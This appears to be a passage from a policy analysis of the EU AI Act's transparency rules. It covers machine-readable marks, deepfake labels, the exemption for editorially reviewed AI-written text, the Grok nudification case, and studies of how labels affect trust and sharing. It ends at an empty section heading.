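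The reply is legally convincing, because a provider that uses signed metadata and a good watermark shouldn't be fined when a skilled attacker defeats both. But the more failures the law excuses on grounds of feasibility, the less the public can learn from the marks. A positive result from a sound detector is useful evidence that AI made or altered something, but little can be concluded from a negative result, because the content may be genuine, too short, heavily edited, stripped of its marks or the product of a system that never added any.

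Much therefore depends on who decides what is feasible. The Commission suggests that providers that don't sign the Code compare their own methods with its measures and explain any gaps, which makes the Code the practical minimum for everyone. The AI Office plans to review it at least every two years, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. That is a long time in this field, so authorities would do well to test marks themselves between reviews, using the compression, cropping and reposting that pictures routinely undergo online.

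## Labels on deepfakes

The first part of Article 50(4) requires a label that people can see or hear, in addition to the machine-readable mark. Anyone who uses an AI system professionally to make or alter an image, recording or video must disclose that they did so if the result is a deepfake. A political party that uses the lab's generator to make a fake video of an opponent can't rely on the lab's mark, because viewers would need software to find it.

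The duty to label deepfakes falls on the deployer. In the European Commission's reading, an advertising agency that generates an actor for a commercial is a deployer, but its individual designers are not. The agency's client is not a deployer either if it only ordered a commercial and left the use of AI to the agency. The rule also applies to companies outside the EU that expect people in the EU to see their deepfakes, for example because they post them on the open internet.

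Deployers had to label deepfakes from 2 August 2026 and, as DLA Piper (2026) notes, got no extra time to comply. Deepfakes are exempt where the law authorises their use for fighting crime.

### What makes something a deepfake

Article 3(60) defines deepfakes as images, audio or video, so text can't be one. The European Commission divides the rest of the definition into four tests, and content must meet all of them:

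- **Resemblance.** The content must be very similar to its subject, though not identical. Distinctive features count most.
- **Existing.** The subject must be real or realistic. The Commission includes people and things that could plausibly exist, and leaves out dragons and elephants driving cars.
- **Persons, objects, places, entities or events.** A person's voice or way of performing counts as well as their face. "Entities" means animals and other living things.
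- **False appearance.** The content "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful". The deployer doesn't need to intend to deceive anyone.

For the last test, deployers have to consider everyone they can reasonably expect to see the content. If it is likely to fool children or elderly people, it may count as a deepfake even if it would not fool most adults. Context can also count in the deployer's favour. For example, cinema audiences don't expect special effects to be real.

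Minor edits usually don't create a deepfake. The Commission's examples include colour correction, noise reduction and removing a passer-by from the background. Removing a passer-by can matter more in a news photograph, where people rely on the background to understand what happened.

The law firm Reed Smith points out that all this is much broader than the everyday meaning of "deepfake", which suggests impersonation or malice. It adds that the tech industry had hoped for a narrower final version. The broadest part is probably the Commission's reading of "existing". The Act requires content to resemble existing persons, and an invented face may resemble nobody in particular. DLA Piper calls "existing" the key word and links it to the risk of impersonation. A court could therefore decide that a wholly invented person is not a deepfake. The Commission answers that invented people can deceive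 too. That is true, but it supports changing the definition more than it supports ignoring the word "existing".

### Five examples

The table applies the Commission's reading.

| Content | Is it a deepfake? | Label |
|---|---|---|
| An advertisement in which a realistic synthetic actor tests a real product | Yes, although a court might disagree if the actor resembles no real person | Full label |
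| A politician's cloned voice in a campaign message | Yes, even if the politician agreed | Full label, spoken at the start |
| A retouched product photo | No, if AI only corrected the colours or replaced the background; yes, if the product looks better than it is | None, or full label |
| A satirical clip of a minister | Yes, if it looks or sounds real | Lighter disclosure if the satire is evident; otherwise full label |
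| A film scene | No, for an AI-made landscape behind real actors; yes, for a de-aged actor or a replica of a dead one | None, or lighter disclosure |

The politician's consent makes no difference because the definition doesn't mention it. One of the Commission's examples is a realistic avatar of a chief executive congratulating staff on the year's results. The executive would normally have approved the avatar, but listeners still hear words that the executive never spoke.

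Product photos are the hardest case for a business. A photo of a real car against an AI-generated mountain road needs no label as long as it doesn't mislead buyers about the car. If AI also makes the paint look deeper and the interior look larger, the photo is a deepfake. It may also be misleading advertising, even with an AI label.

### Art, satire and film

Deepfakes in "evidently" artistic, creative, satirical, fictional or similar works still need a disclosure, but the disclosure must not interfere with people's enjoyment of the work. A film with a de-aged actor doesn't need an icon over the actor's face.

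The European Commission interprets this exception strictly. The audience must be able to recognise the type of work from its style, where it appears and what people expect there. A sketch on a comedy programme easily qualifies, but it probably wouldn't if it were posted on an account that looks like a news channel. If a work both informs and entertains, the full label applies, so a documentary maker can't rely on artistic freedom to leave an invented historical scene unlabelled. The Commission also denies the exception to realistic AI-generated Holocaust scenes shared on social media.

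Advertisements can occasionally qualify as creative or fictional, but not if they only demonstrate what a product does, even when the synthetic person holding the product is imaginatively designed.

### Personal use

The labelling duty doesn't apply to people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes. The Commission's examples include deepfakes of household members and deepfakes that people make in a personal capacity and spread on social media. A private individual can therefore post a fake video of a prime minister to millions of viewers without having to label it under the AI Act, though other laws may well apply.

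Someone who regularly earns money from an activity, as most influencers do, is acting professionally. The exclusion doesn't apply to a volunteer who makes videos on behalf of a party either, because the party is the deployer. The provider of the AI system must mark the output in every case, even when the use is personal, such as a family Christmas card.

### The common icon

Section 2 of the Transparency Code sets out how deployers that sign it should label deepfakes. The label's main visual element is the capital letters "AI". Signatories can use a free EU icon or design their own with the same letters, which they can change to the national language only where national law doesn't allow English. The EU icon comes in three versions: "AI generated" for wholly artificial content, "AI modified" for altered content, and a basic "AI" to which deployers can add their own explanation. They may also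 add a second layer that opens on a click and shows, for instance, that only a face was changed. A deployer that uses the icon would still breach Article 50 if the icon were too small for people to notice.

Placement depends on the type of content:

| Content | What signatories commit to |
|---|---|
| Image | A label on the image, clear of other elements, for example in the top right corner |
| Video | A label at the start, after every interruption and, where possible, at regular intervals |
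| Audio | A short spoken disclaimer at the start, in the language of the recording or English; where appropriate, reminders in long or live audio, at least after interruptions; a visual label too if there is a screen |
| Artistic work online | A label that may sit beside the picture or player, visible without a click |
| Artistic work in a cinema or gallery | A notice that may appear at the entrance, on the ticket, in a leaflet or on the packaging |
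| Internal training video | A notice that staff see before the video, for example in the training software |

The labels are repeated partly because people join a live stream late or share a ten-second clip. Orrick warns that a notice only in a film's end credits comes too late under Article 50(5). The Code's accessibility examples include a vibration that warns people with hearing impairments before a deepfake recording plays.

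Section 2 also asks for internal procedures in proportion to the signatory's size. Signatories document how they label deepfakes, with real examples, and make the staff and contractors involved aware of the rules. Those that regularly make deepfakes should, where appropriate, check that the labels are there. If someone gives good reasons for reporting a missing or wrong label, the signatory has to review the case and correct any breach without undue delay. A public channel for such reports is optional.

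### When someone reposts a deepfake

Suppose the party properly labels its fake video, and a supporter downloads it, crops out the icon and posts it again. The party has still met its duty. The supporter didn't use AI to make the video, so they are not a deployer and the Act doesn't require them to add a new label. The social network that hosts the copy isn't a deployer either.

Under the Act, the European Commission expects deployers to limit this problem from the start by taking proportionate steps to keep the label visible as the content travels, such as adding a clause to a contract with a distributor. The Transparency Code calls for deployers to embed the label in the content or use an equivalent that appears to be on it. A deployer doesn't have to plan for every possible audience, though. If a company shows a video only to subscribers, it can judge the video by how those subscribers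 would understand it.

Very large platforms also have to reduce systemic risks under the Digital Services Act (DSA), and Article 35(1)(k) lists prominent markings on deceptive images, audio and video as one way to do so. That provision covers fakes made with any tool, including ordinary editing software, and applies to the platform that shows the content. Because marking is only one possible measure, a platform can argue that other measures work better.

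The two laws can overlap. If a platform offers an "AI-generated" option for uploaded videos, the party can use it to meet its own duty under the AI Act, provided the resulting label is clear enough. The party remains responsible if it forgets to use the option. A platform that makes deepfakes for its own advertising becomes a deployer and must label them too.

### Some deepfakes are banned

Labelling an unlawful deepfake doesn't make it lawful. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has also banned some AI systems because of what they produce. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the new points (ba) and (bb) of Article 5(1). The first covers systems that generate or manipulate realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or showing the person in sexually explicit activities, without that person's explicit consent. The second covers child sexual abuse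 material, regardless of consent.

Both points prohibit selling such a system, putting it into service or using it. Breaches are subject to the Act's highest maximum fine, which applies to prohibited practices.

The ban in the provisional agreement of May 2026 covered both apps built to undress people in photographs and systems released without reasonable safety measures, as the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) reported. According to Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, providers now need adequate technical safeguards, such as safe prompt design or abuse detection. Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026) reports that the Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, so providers have to comply before they know exactly what safeguards the Commission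 expects.

This ban probably doesn't cover a person who privately uses such an app on a photo of a colleague either, because the Act's exclusion for personal use applies to all obligations on deployers. That person's conduct is a matter for criminal law. The ban is aimed mainly at the companies that supply the tool.

### Why a label would not have helped in the Grok case

In late 2025 and early 2026, people on the social network X used Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexualised images of real people. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* describes how they altered ordinary photos that women, celebrities, politicians and reportedly children had posted online. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more.

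An AI label would have told viewers very little, because many of the requests openly named Grok. The people who spread the pictures generally didn't need anyone to think they were real. Michael McNamara, one of the European Parliament's two lead negotiators on the Omnibus, said in the Parliament's *AI Act* press release that nudification apps serve to humiliate, degrade and objectify people, overwhelmingly women. A picture labelled "AI generated" can still do all of that. Most of the people who made the requests would also have fallen under the exclusion for personal use.

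The Commission opened a formal investigation of X on 26 January 2026. It used the DSA because neither the labelling duty nor the ban applied yet. The Commission is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions to its platform in the EU (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The legal basis is Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA (Bellissens, *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*, 2026). On the same day, the Commission widened an older investigation into how X recommends posts.

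Vergnolle studied X's three annual risk reports and found that none of them assessed Grok. One report rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle concludes from the companies' legal and technical links that Grok is either part of X or a related system, so X should have covered it, though X might argue that Grok is a separate service.

xAI announced technical restrictions in January. They didn't solve the problem. In June, Wired still found dozens of non-consensual sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's own website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026), and guides to getting round the restrictions were circulating publicly.

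The case was still undecided when Vergnolle wrote about it on 3 December 2026, more than ten months after it opened. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed a new ban or just firmer enforcement of existing laws. For X, firmer enforcement is a fairly convincing answer, since the DSA already required the platform to look for this risk. But the DSA's systemic risk duties apply only to very large platforms and search engines, so they don't cover a small company that sells a nudification app from its own website. The new ban applies to such a company directly.

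### Do labels change what people believe or share?

The Commission tested its icon in several member states before publishing it. People noticed all the designs, but versions with a word such as "modified" were significantly clearer and more noticeable, according to an annex to the Transparency Code. The annex does not report whether the icon affected people's beliefs about the content or their decisions to share it.

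Academic experiments have tested the effects of labels, but mostly with labels other than those for deepfakes. In *People Are Skeptical of Headlines Labeled as AI-Generated, Even if True or Human-Made* (2024), Altay and Gilardi showed news headlines to 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. An "AI-generated" label made people rate headlines as less accurate and made them less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false and even when humans had written them. The effect was about a third as large as that of a "false" label. An honest company that labels a harmless video may therefore lose some trust, which gives it a reason to argue that the video isn't a deepfake.

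People may find a video harder to discount than a headline. *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments with about 670 people in total. Participants watched a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing, and some of them first read a warning that the video was fake. The warning reduced the video's influence but didn't eliminate it. Some participants who believed the warning still relied on the confession when they judged the person's guilt.

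Labels on some content can also change how people see unlabeled content. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) tested this with fact-checking labels in *The Implied Truth Effect*. In their second experiment, 1,568 Americans said which headlines they would consider sharing. One group saw no labels, another saw "false" on some of the false headlines, and a third also saw "true" on some of the true ones.

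| Labels in use | Would share false headlines labelled "false" | Would share false headlines without a label |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 29.8% |
| "False" only | 16.1% | 36.2% |
| "False" and "true" | 13.7% | 26.9% |

When "false" labels were the only labels in use, people became more willing to share false headlines that had no label, apparently because they assumed someone had checked them. Sharing fell by 13.7 percentage points for labelled false headlines and rose by 6.4 points for unlabelled ones. If those effects stayed constant, labels would reduce the total sharing of false headlines only if they covered more than about a third of them (6.4 / 20.1). This is a rough guide at best, because the effect on unlabelled headlines would probably shrink if labels were rare.

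Labelling content as AI-generated is a weaker claim than labelling it false, so it may do less to make unlabelled content seem true. Any such effect would still be worrying for Article 50(4), because the deepfakes most likely to go unlabelled are the ones made to deceive.

### What if the people who deceive never label?

The obvious objection to the labelling duty is that the people behind the worst deepfakes will ignore it. A fraudster who clones a finance minister's voice to sell fake investments won't label the recording. The fraudster is also hard to find and may be outside Europe, so the threat of a fine is a weak deterrent. Private individuals can do plenty of damage too, and they mostly have no duty to label. On this view, the rule burdens advertisers and film studios while the worst deepfakes circulate as before, and the lack of a label may even make them look slightly more credible.

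The objection is right about fraud. Other rules have to address it, and there are signs that they can. On 3 December 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta had breached the DSA by failing to protect people on Facebook and Instagram from scam advertisements. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) lists AI-made impersonations of public figures among the tactics Meta had not sufficiently assessed. The remedies it suggests don't depend on scammers being honest, and include verifying who advertisers are, making scams easier to report and exchanging warnings with banks. Meta can still contest the findings.

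Labelling requirements have more effect on people who can be identified and have something to lose. Political parties, agencies, broadcasters and companies make many realistic fakes, and some would leave viewers in doubt if the law allowed it. Article 50(4) also makes it simpler for authorities to bring a case against them. An authority only has to show that a party used AI to make a deepfake and didn't say so, whereas punishing the party for deceiving voters might require proof of what it intended and what viewers believed.

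The provider's invisible mark could help when the maker of a deepfake video doesn't label it, because a platform that detects the mark can show its own label. This would also make the absence of a label less misleading. If the Commission wants Article 50(4) to help against people who ignore it, using the DSA to press the largest platforms to detect marks would probably achieve more than stricter rules on where law-abiding advertisers put their icons.

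## AI-written text that informs the public

The second part of Article 50(4) deals with text, which the deepfake rule leaves out. A deployer that uses AI to write or alter a text must disclose this if the purpose of publishing the text is to inform people about "matters of public interest".

The deployer doesn't have to disclose anything if the text has gone through "human review or editorial control" and a person or organisation has "editorial responsibility" for publishing it. The Transparency Code reproduces the full wording of this exception. The deployer also doesn't have to disclose uses that the law authorises for fighting crime, such as an AI-written police warning about a terrorist threat.

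A newspaper can have AI draft every story and publish them all without visible labels, as long as an editor really checks each one and the newspaper takes responsibility for it. The provider of the AI system must still put machine-readable marks on the text, as Orrick notes.

### Which texts the rule covers

Under the European Commission's Transparency Guidelines, a text counts as published if a fairly large and open-ended number of unrelated people can read it, at once or one after another. This applies whether or not the text is behind a paywall. Private letters, pages on a company's internal network and messages in a small closed group do not count as published.

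Informing the public means communicating knowledge, opinions or facts, so opinion columns count as well as news. An AI-written fantasy novel does not.

The Commission interprets "public interest" broadly to include politics, public services, the courts, health, security, the environment and consumer safety, as well as any economic, scientific or cultural development that people might debate. One of its examples is a lifestyle website's article on how different diets affect a disease. Most of what a newspaper prints would qualify. Advertisements and product descriptions are outside the rule unless they make claims about matters such as health, safety or sustainability.

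The exclusion for purely personal use applies here too, so someone who uses AI to write a hobby blog about politics probably doesn't have to label it.

### What counts as review

The Guidelines describe human review as a deliberate examination of a text's substance by someone with relevant knowledge and professional judgement. Editorial control means that a responsible editor actually uses the power to approve, change or reject the text based on its substance. Either is enough, but both include checking the facts.

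It is not enough to run a spell-check or an automated review, to have an editorial policy that exists only on paper, or to have an editor approve an article without engaging with it.

The exemption no longer applies if AI makes substantive changes after the editor has signed off. A newsroom that uses AI to shorten approved articles for its phone app would have to check the short versions as well, or label them.

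Editorial responsibility means ultimate legal responsibility for the publication, which a person, an editorial board or a company can hold. The Commission also wants the responsible party's name and contact details to be public and easy to find. Listing them in a website's terms and conditions is enough, although that would not be enough for the AI label itself. The Act doesn't mention contact details, so an anonymous site that genuinely reviews its articles could argue that it qualifies without them.

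### Six examples of published text

| Text | Does it need a label? |
|---|---|
| Automated election-results stories, one for each town | Yes, unless an editor checks each story |
| A reporter's article that AI has polished | No, if an editor checks the substance after the polishing |
| A machine-translated wire report | Yes, unless someone reviews the translation |
| A ministry's web page about a new benefit, drafted by AI | No, if a knowledgeable official checks it and the ministry takes responsibility |
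| A company's press release, drafted by AI | No for ordinary advertising; yes for investor news or health claims, unless a competent person reviews them |
| An AI-run news site with no editor | Yes, on every article |

The election stories are a difficult case because they are meant to be published quickly. A newspaper might publish 300 of them in an hour, and an editor who approved the software and the data feed the week before hasn't examined any of the texts, so the newspaper should label them. If the software only inserts numbers into fixed sentences, it probably isn't an AI system, and the rule wouldn't apply.

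Article 50(2) exempts standard editing from the requirement for machine-readable marks, but the disclosure rule in Article 50(4) has no such exception. Read literally, Article 50(4) treats a text as altered even if an AI tool only corrected the reporter's commas. A court would be unlikely to read it that way, and a newspaper is exempt anyway if an editor reviews the article and the newspaper takes editorial responsibility for it.

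Translations do not need a machine-readable mark either, but the Commission's examples of text that can go without a visible label include a translated article only if a person has reviewed the translation. An unreviewed translation of a wire report therefore seems to need a visible label but no machine-readable mark. The reviewer would presumably have to understand both languages, since a mistranslated quotation can still read naturally.

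The exemption also applies outside the press. The Commission gives as examples public safety warnings that an official approves and sustainability reports that a listed company's compliance staff review. If a newspaper prints a company's AI-written press release, the newspaper is not the deployer, because it didn't use the AI.

The Commission specifically says that an AI-run site can't avoid the disclosure requirement by having a second AI system edit its articles while a person corrects the grammar.

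A label can go above the text, near the headline or in the publication details at the start. Signatories of the Transparency Code use the EU's "AI" icon or an equivalent. Where appropriate, they can label only the part that AI wrote.

### News summaries in chatbots and search engines

If a newspaper's website carries an AI-written summary of its own reporter's article about a town council decision, the summary needs a label unless someone has reviewed it. Article 50(4) doesn't apply when a reader asks a chatbot to summarise the same article, because in the Commission's view a summary that only that reader can see isn't published.

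AI summaries at the top of search results fall between a chatbot's answer and published text. A summary that the search engine writes for one person's query resembles the chatbot's answer. But if the engine stores a summary and shows it to everyone who types the same question, it reaches many unrelated readers one after another, which fits the Commission's description of publication. The search company would then have to label the summary or have someone review it, and only labeling is realistic at that scale.

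The other transparency rules can still apply to a private summary. A single question and reply can count as an interaction under Article 50(1), and the Guidelines exempt AI search from that rule only where it finds information without generating or modifying content. Article 50(2) also requires a machine-readable mark on summaries. People will therefore often learn that AI wrote the summary, but not whether anyone checked it, and usually nobody has.

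### What evidence a publisher should keep

Under the Transparency Code, signatories that aren't media companies must have a policy, proportionate to their size, for human review or editorial control. The policy must give the name, role and contact details of whoever holds editorial responsibility, and describe the procedures and staff that ensure review before publication. The Code expressly doesn't require a record of each review.

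Media companies already subject to editorial standards and media regulation or self-regulation can rely on their existing procedures, according to *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (IRIS Legal Observations).

This restraint is justified because giving a state authority access to a file on every article could expose unpublished drafts and confidential sources. The Code states that the commitment must not affect media freedom or the protection of sources.

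But a policy can only show that a newsroom intends to review its articles. If an authority doubts that anyone checked a particular story, the publisher will want evidence about that story. The most useful evidence would be the version history that many publishing systems already keep, showing the AI draft, the changes people made, and who approved the final text and when. A short note of which facts the editor checked would also help. The Code allows publishers to keep such records but doesn't require it.

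Some media companies will also have formally declared that they review AI content. Article 18 of the European Media Freedom Act lets them declare their editorial standards to very large platforms in return for some protection when those platforms moderate their content. Taylor Wessing's *The DSA, the EMFA and the AI content conundrum* points out that a company that declares human oversight of its AI content is in effect also claiming the Article 50(4) exemption. But the exemption depends on how each text was handled, which a declaration covering the whole outlet does not establish.

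### How much AI text do newspapers publish?

The best figures come from the United States. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska et al., 2025) used Pangram, a commercial AI detector, to check 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers published online between mid-June and mid-September 2025. Pangram classified 5.2% of them as AI-generated and 3.9% as a mixture of human and AI writing.

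| Articles | Share that Pangram flagged as wholly or partly AI-written |
|---|---|
| All articles in the sample | 9.1% |
| Newspapers with a circulation above 100,000 | 1.7% |
| Newspapers with a circulation below 100,000 | 9.3% |
| Articles in English | 8.0% |
| Articles in other languages, mostly Spanish | 31.0% |
| Opinion pieces in three leading national newspapers | 4.6% |
| Other articles in the same three newspapers | 0.7% |

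Some of the researchers work for Pangram's maker, so the detector's accuracy is worth checking. The company reports that Pangram wrongly flags about 1 in 100,000 human-written news articles, while another research team put the rate at 8 in 10,000. Even at the higher rate, only about 150 of the 17,059 flagged articles would be mistakes.

In a test on 1,000 of the articles, a second detector, GPTZero, agreed with 98.4% of Pangram's "human" labels but only 78.4% of its "AI" labels. If those rates held for the whole sample, GPTZero would have flagged about 8.6% of it. That is close to Pangram's total, but some of the flagged articles would be different. The overall figure is therefore more trustworthy than the label on any one article. Neither tool can detect whether an editor reviewed the text.

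Readers were almost never told that AI had been used. Russell and colleagues checked 200 articles flagged for AI use by hand, each from a different newspaper, and found a disclosure in seven. Of the 200 newspapers, 186 had no public policy on AI, 12 allowed it and two banned it. One outlet, the *Argonaut*, consisted entirely of AI-written articles under the names of invented reporters.

In the same audit, researchers fact-checked 100 articles that Pangram had labelled AI-generated and 100 that it had labelled human-written. They found at least one made-up claim, such as a fabricated quotation or a wrong statistic, in 41 of the articles labelled AI-generated and 5 of those labelled human-written. A gap that large suggests that many of the AI articles never had the fact-check that the EU exemption requires as a minimum, although a single error doesn't prove that nobody checked, because editors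 miss things.

Guest contributors to opinion pages, such as politicians and chief executives, were much more likely to use AI than the newspapers' regular columnists, and the editors may not have known. Under the AI Act, a politician who used AI to write a piece would be the deployer, and the newspaper's editing could supply the review. But an editor who doesn't know that AI wrote a piece may not think to check whether its quotations are real. Russell and colleagues suggest asking contributors to declare their use of AI when they submit, which would cost a newspaper almost nothing.

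Nobody seems to have published a comparable audit of newspapers in the EU. *From Perceptions To Evidence* (2026) trained a detector for Turkish news because earlier research on AI in Turkey's media relied heavily on interviews with small numbers of journalists. Interviews are weak evidence of how much AI is used, since journalists may not admit to using it or know how much their colleagues use it.

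*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that about 24% of crawlable web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. This figure covers pages of every kind, so it can't be used as an estimate for European news, but it suggests that the American newspaper figures from summer 2025 may already be too low.

### Labels and readers' trust

Russell and colleagues cite Pew Research Center surveys in which 76% of Americans considered it highly important to know whether AI wrote what they were reading, and 56% said they would have less confidence in an article if they knew AI had written it. In another survey they cite, only 19% of people were comfortable with AI-generated news, and 30% with news that combined human and AI work.

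Experiments support this. Russell and colleagues cite two 2025 studies in which disclosing machine authorship made news seem less credible. In Altay and Gilardi's headline experiment, an AI label lowered trust even in true headlines. The label didn't mention human review, so the experiment can't show how readers would react to "drafted by AI, checked by our editors".

Lower credibility doesn't necessarily make a text less persuasive. According to research that Russell and colleagues review, labels often fail to reduce the persuasive effect of AI-written messages. A label on an AI-written opinion piece might therefore make readers trust the newspaper somewhat less without doing much to protect them from the argument.

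All this gives publishers a strong commercial reason to claim the exemption. A newspaper that labels its AI-assisted articles may look less reliable than a competitor that uses just as much AI but doesn't label it.

### Does the exemption go too far?

The Act gives publishers roughly the rule they wanted. In a statement for Press Freedom Day, EMMA and ENPA (2025), the European associations of magazine and newspaper publishers, called for clear labels on synthetic content. They added that this should not stop editorial teams from using AI if the final product was "duly reviewed by a human" and someone was legally or editorially responsible for it. The Act already contained a similar exemption, so the associations were defending it before the Commission wrote its Guidelines.

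In *Transparency must be put back at the heart of the AI Act*, a joint statement from the second half of 2023, the European Federation of Journalists and several authors' groups, including CEATL and ECSA, had earlier backed a broader requirement, "mandatory labelling of all content artificially generated or manipulated". Taken literally, that includes articles an editor has reviewed. But the statement also dealt with AI training and authors' livelihoods, and its signatories may not have been thinking of a reporter who uses AI to tidy up a draft.

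*AI-generated journalism* (2024), an article in *Internet Policy Review*, examined media organisations that produce text with generative AI and called for the detailed transparency requirements to take readers' interests into account. The Guidelines partly do so by requiring fact-checking, but a reader who sees no label still can't tell whether an article was produced without AI or was drafted by AI and approved by an editor.

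Under the exemption, most AI-assisted journalism needs no disclosure, at least at newspapers with enough editors to review it. The rule is reasonable for those newspapers. An editor who has checked an article is answerable for every sentence in it, regardless of who or what drafted it, and a label would make readers doubt accurate reporting. Requiring newsrooms to justify their drafting methods to a public authority would also intrude on the press.

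The case is much weaker for newspapers that use AI because they can't afford editors. In the American audit, smaller newspapers used far more AI than large ones. European newspapers in the same position would often fail the test for real review and so have to label their articles, but the Code doesn't require them to keep records that would show this.

Authorities could deal with this without monitoring newsrooms generally. If an unlabelled article contains a fabricated quotation, they would have good reason to ask who checked the article and to see its version history, with any confidential sources removed. A publisher that reviewed the article should be able to answer within a day.

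## How ready companies and national authorities were

Companies that sign the Transparency Code promise to follow Article 50. The European Commission's public list of signatories had 266 names on 18 November 2026, up from about 190 at the end of July. Section 1, on machine-readable marks, had 103 signatories and Section 2, on visible labels, had 219, so 56 organisations had signed both. It is harder to find out what companies' products actually do. The most detailed evidence is a 2025 audit of 50 image generators, conducted before the rules applied, which found no machine-readable mark for 31 of them.

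### Who signed the Transparency Code

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed Section 1 of the Code, which commits them to marking what their products generate. None of them signed Section 2, which covers deepfakes they make themselves, for example in their own advertising. The Act still requires them to label those deepfakes.

About half of the July signatories were small, young companies. The longer list also includes Lufthansa, the energy company Iberdrola, the jeweller Bulgari, the National Bank of Romania and the European Court of Auditors. Local offices of the advertising agency McCann account for seven of the Section 2 signatories, and those of the media agency Universal Media for another seven, so the total slightly overstates how many separate businesses signed. Section 1 is open to model developers and to companies that sell marking or detection tools, which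 have no duty under Article 50(2), so probably fewer than 103 companies have promised to mark the output of their own generators.

Adobe, Amazon, Apple, Midjourney, Stability AI, TikTok and xAI are not on the list, although all of them offer generative tools.

Few well-known publishers have signed. The news outlets on the list are mostly Lithuanian (15min, Delfi, Lrytas and Bernardinai.lt) or Greek (Alter Ego Media, Dimokratia, Eleftheria and several smaller sites). No large newspaper or public broadcaster from Germany, France, Italy or Spain appears. Large publishers may see little to gain, since a newspaper doesn't have to label AI-assisted articles that its editors review. Some small publishers disclose more than they need to. Techkoll's *Tysk lag om AI-förordningen gäller från 29 juli, Bundesnetzagentur får central roll* (2026), a Swedish news article, states at the top that AI wrote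 it and names the person responsible for reviewing it.

Meta signed the Transparency Code, although it was the main Western lab to refuse the GPAI Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the GPAI Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The Transparency Code probably requires less of Meta. It doesn't cover training data or systemic risk, and Meta was already doing some of what it requires. *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) reports that Meta said it used visible marks, metadata and an invisible watermark on AI-generated images. Amazon signed the GPAI Code in 2025 but not the Transparency Code.

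### What a signature is worth

To join, a company emails the AI Office a form signed by a senior executive. It can withdraw with a letter from an executive of the same rank.

A company that signs the Code of Practice can rely on it to show any authority in the EU how it complies. According to the European Commission's *Benefits of becoming a signatory of the Code of Practice*, enforcement against signatories will focus on whether they adhere to the Code. That should make inspections more predictable, because the company knows in advance what the authority will check.

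The European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* says that authorities will probably need more detailed information from companies that don't sign and may send them more requests for information or access. Different market surveillance authorities will also assess these companies' methods individually. A company that doesn't sign and sells its app in ten countries could therefore have to defend the same watermark to several authorities, which might disagree.

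A signatory can still be fined if its marks or labels fall short of the Act, and the Code doesn't cover the notices for chatbots or emotion recognition. (One passage on the Commission's page says that signatories can rely on the Code for Article 50(3), the rule on emotion recognition, but this is almost certainly a slip for Article 50(4).)

### What an audit of 50 image generators found

The audit by Rijsbosch and colleagues at Maastricht University covered widely used websites and phone apps as well as models on Hugging Face. They made at least two pictures with each generator, including one of "a PhD student" and one deepfake, normally of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. If a generator refused to depict Trump, they asked for a flood in Maastricht instead. They then checked the files' metadata, ran the watermark detectors they could obtain, and read the providers' documentation and any public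 code.

| Where the generator's model comes from | Generators | Machine-readable mark | Fixed visible label | Visible label that users can remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own model | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Another company's model, usually through an API | 15 | 6 (3 on some images only) | 1 | 2 |
| A model or app hosted on Hugging Face | 10 | 2 (1 on some images only) | 0 | 0 |
| A model the company doesn't name | 15 | 3 (1 on some images only) | 1 | 3 |
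| **Total** | **50** | **19 (5 on some images only)** | **4** | **5** |

Companies with their own models did much better than those that built on someone else's. A model's marks often didn't make it into the app's output. Many apps ran on models from Stability AI or Black Forest Labs, which build watermarks into some of their models, but Rijsbosch and colleagues couldn't find the watermark in many of those apps' pictures. OpenAI's metadata didn't automatically reach apps that used its model either. The bank from the earlier example therefore has to check whether the lab's marks are still there in its own product.

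Most of the marks were also weak by the standard of the Transparency Code, which requires signatories to mark images with both signed metadata and a watermark. Only Google's Gemini used both metadata and a watermark, and its metadata wasn't in the signed C2PA format.

The figures for visible labels overstate how far providers fell short, because Rijsbosch and colleagues assumed that the generator had to put a label in the picture. Under the Commission's later guidelines, anyone who uses a generator professionally to make a deepfake must label it, so a provider whose generator adds no visible label isn't necessarily breaking the law. The figures for machine-readable marks better show how much work providers still had to do.

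The audit could have missed some marks, because a provider may use a watermark without disclosing it or publishing a detector. Some products also had no download button, and saving the picture another way may have removed its metadata.

The audit and the Commission's list of signatories suggest that whether a company has signed the Code is a poor guide to how its product marks images. Of the ten generators that ran on their company's own model, only two, ChatGPT and Gemini, belong to companies that have since signed. Six of the other eight already marked their images in 2025. Adobe, which hasn't signed, makes Firefly, the only one of the 50 generators with both a machine-readable mark and a fixed visible label.

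Some products have improved since the audit, when ChatGPT's images had only C2PA metadata. By August 2026 OpenAI was combining C2PA with Google's SynthID watermark and had extended its marking to audio, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. OpenAI said that text would follow as standards matured. ChatGPT was on the market before August, so OpenAI had until 2 December to mark its text too, but it may not have met that deadline because its plan depended on future standards.

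### What three companies had to do

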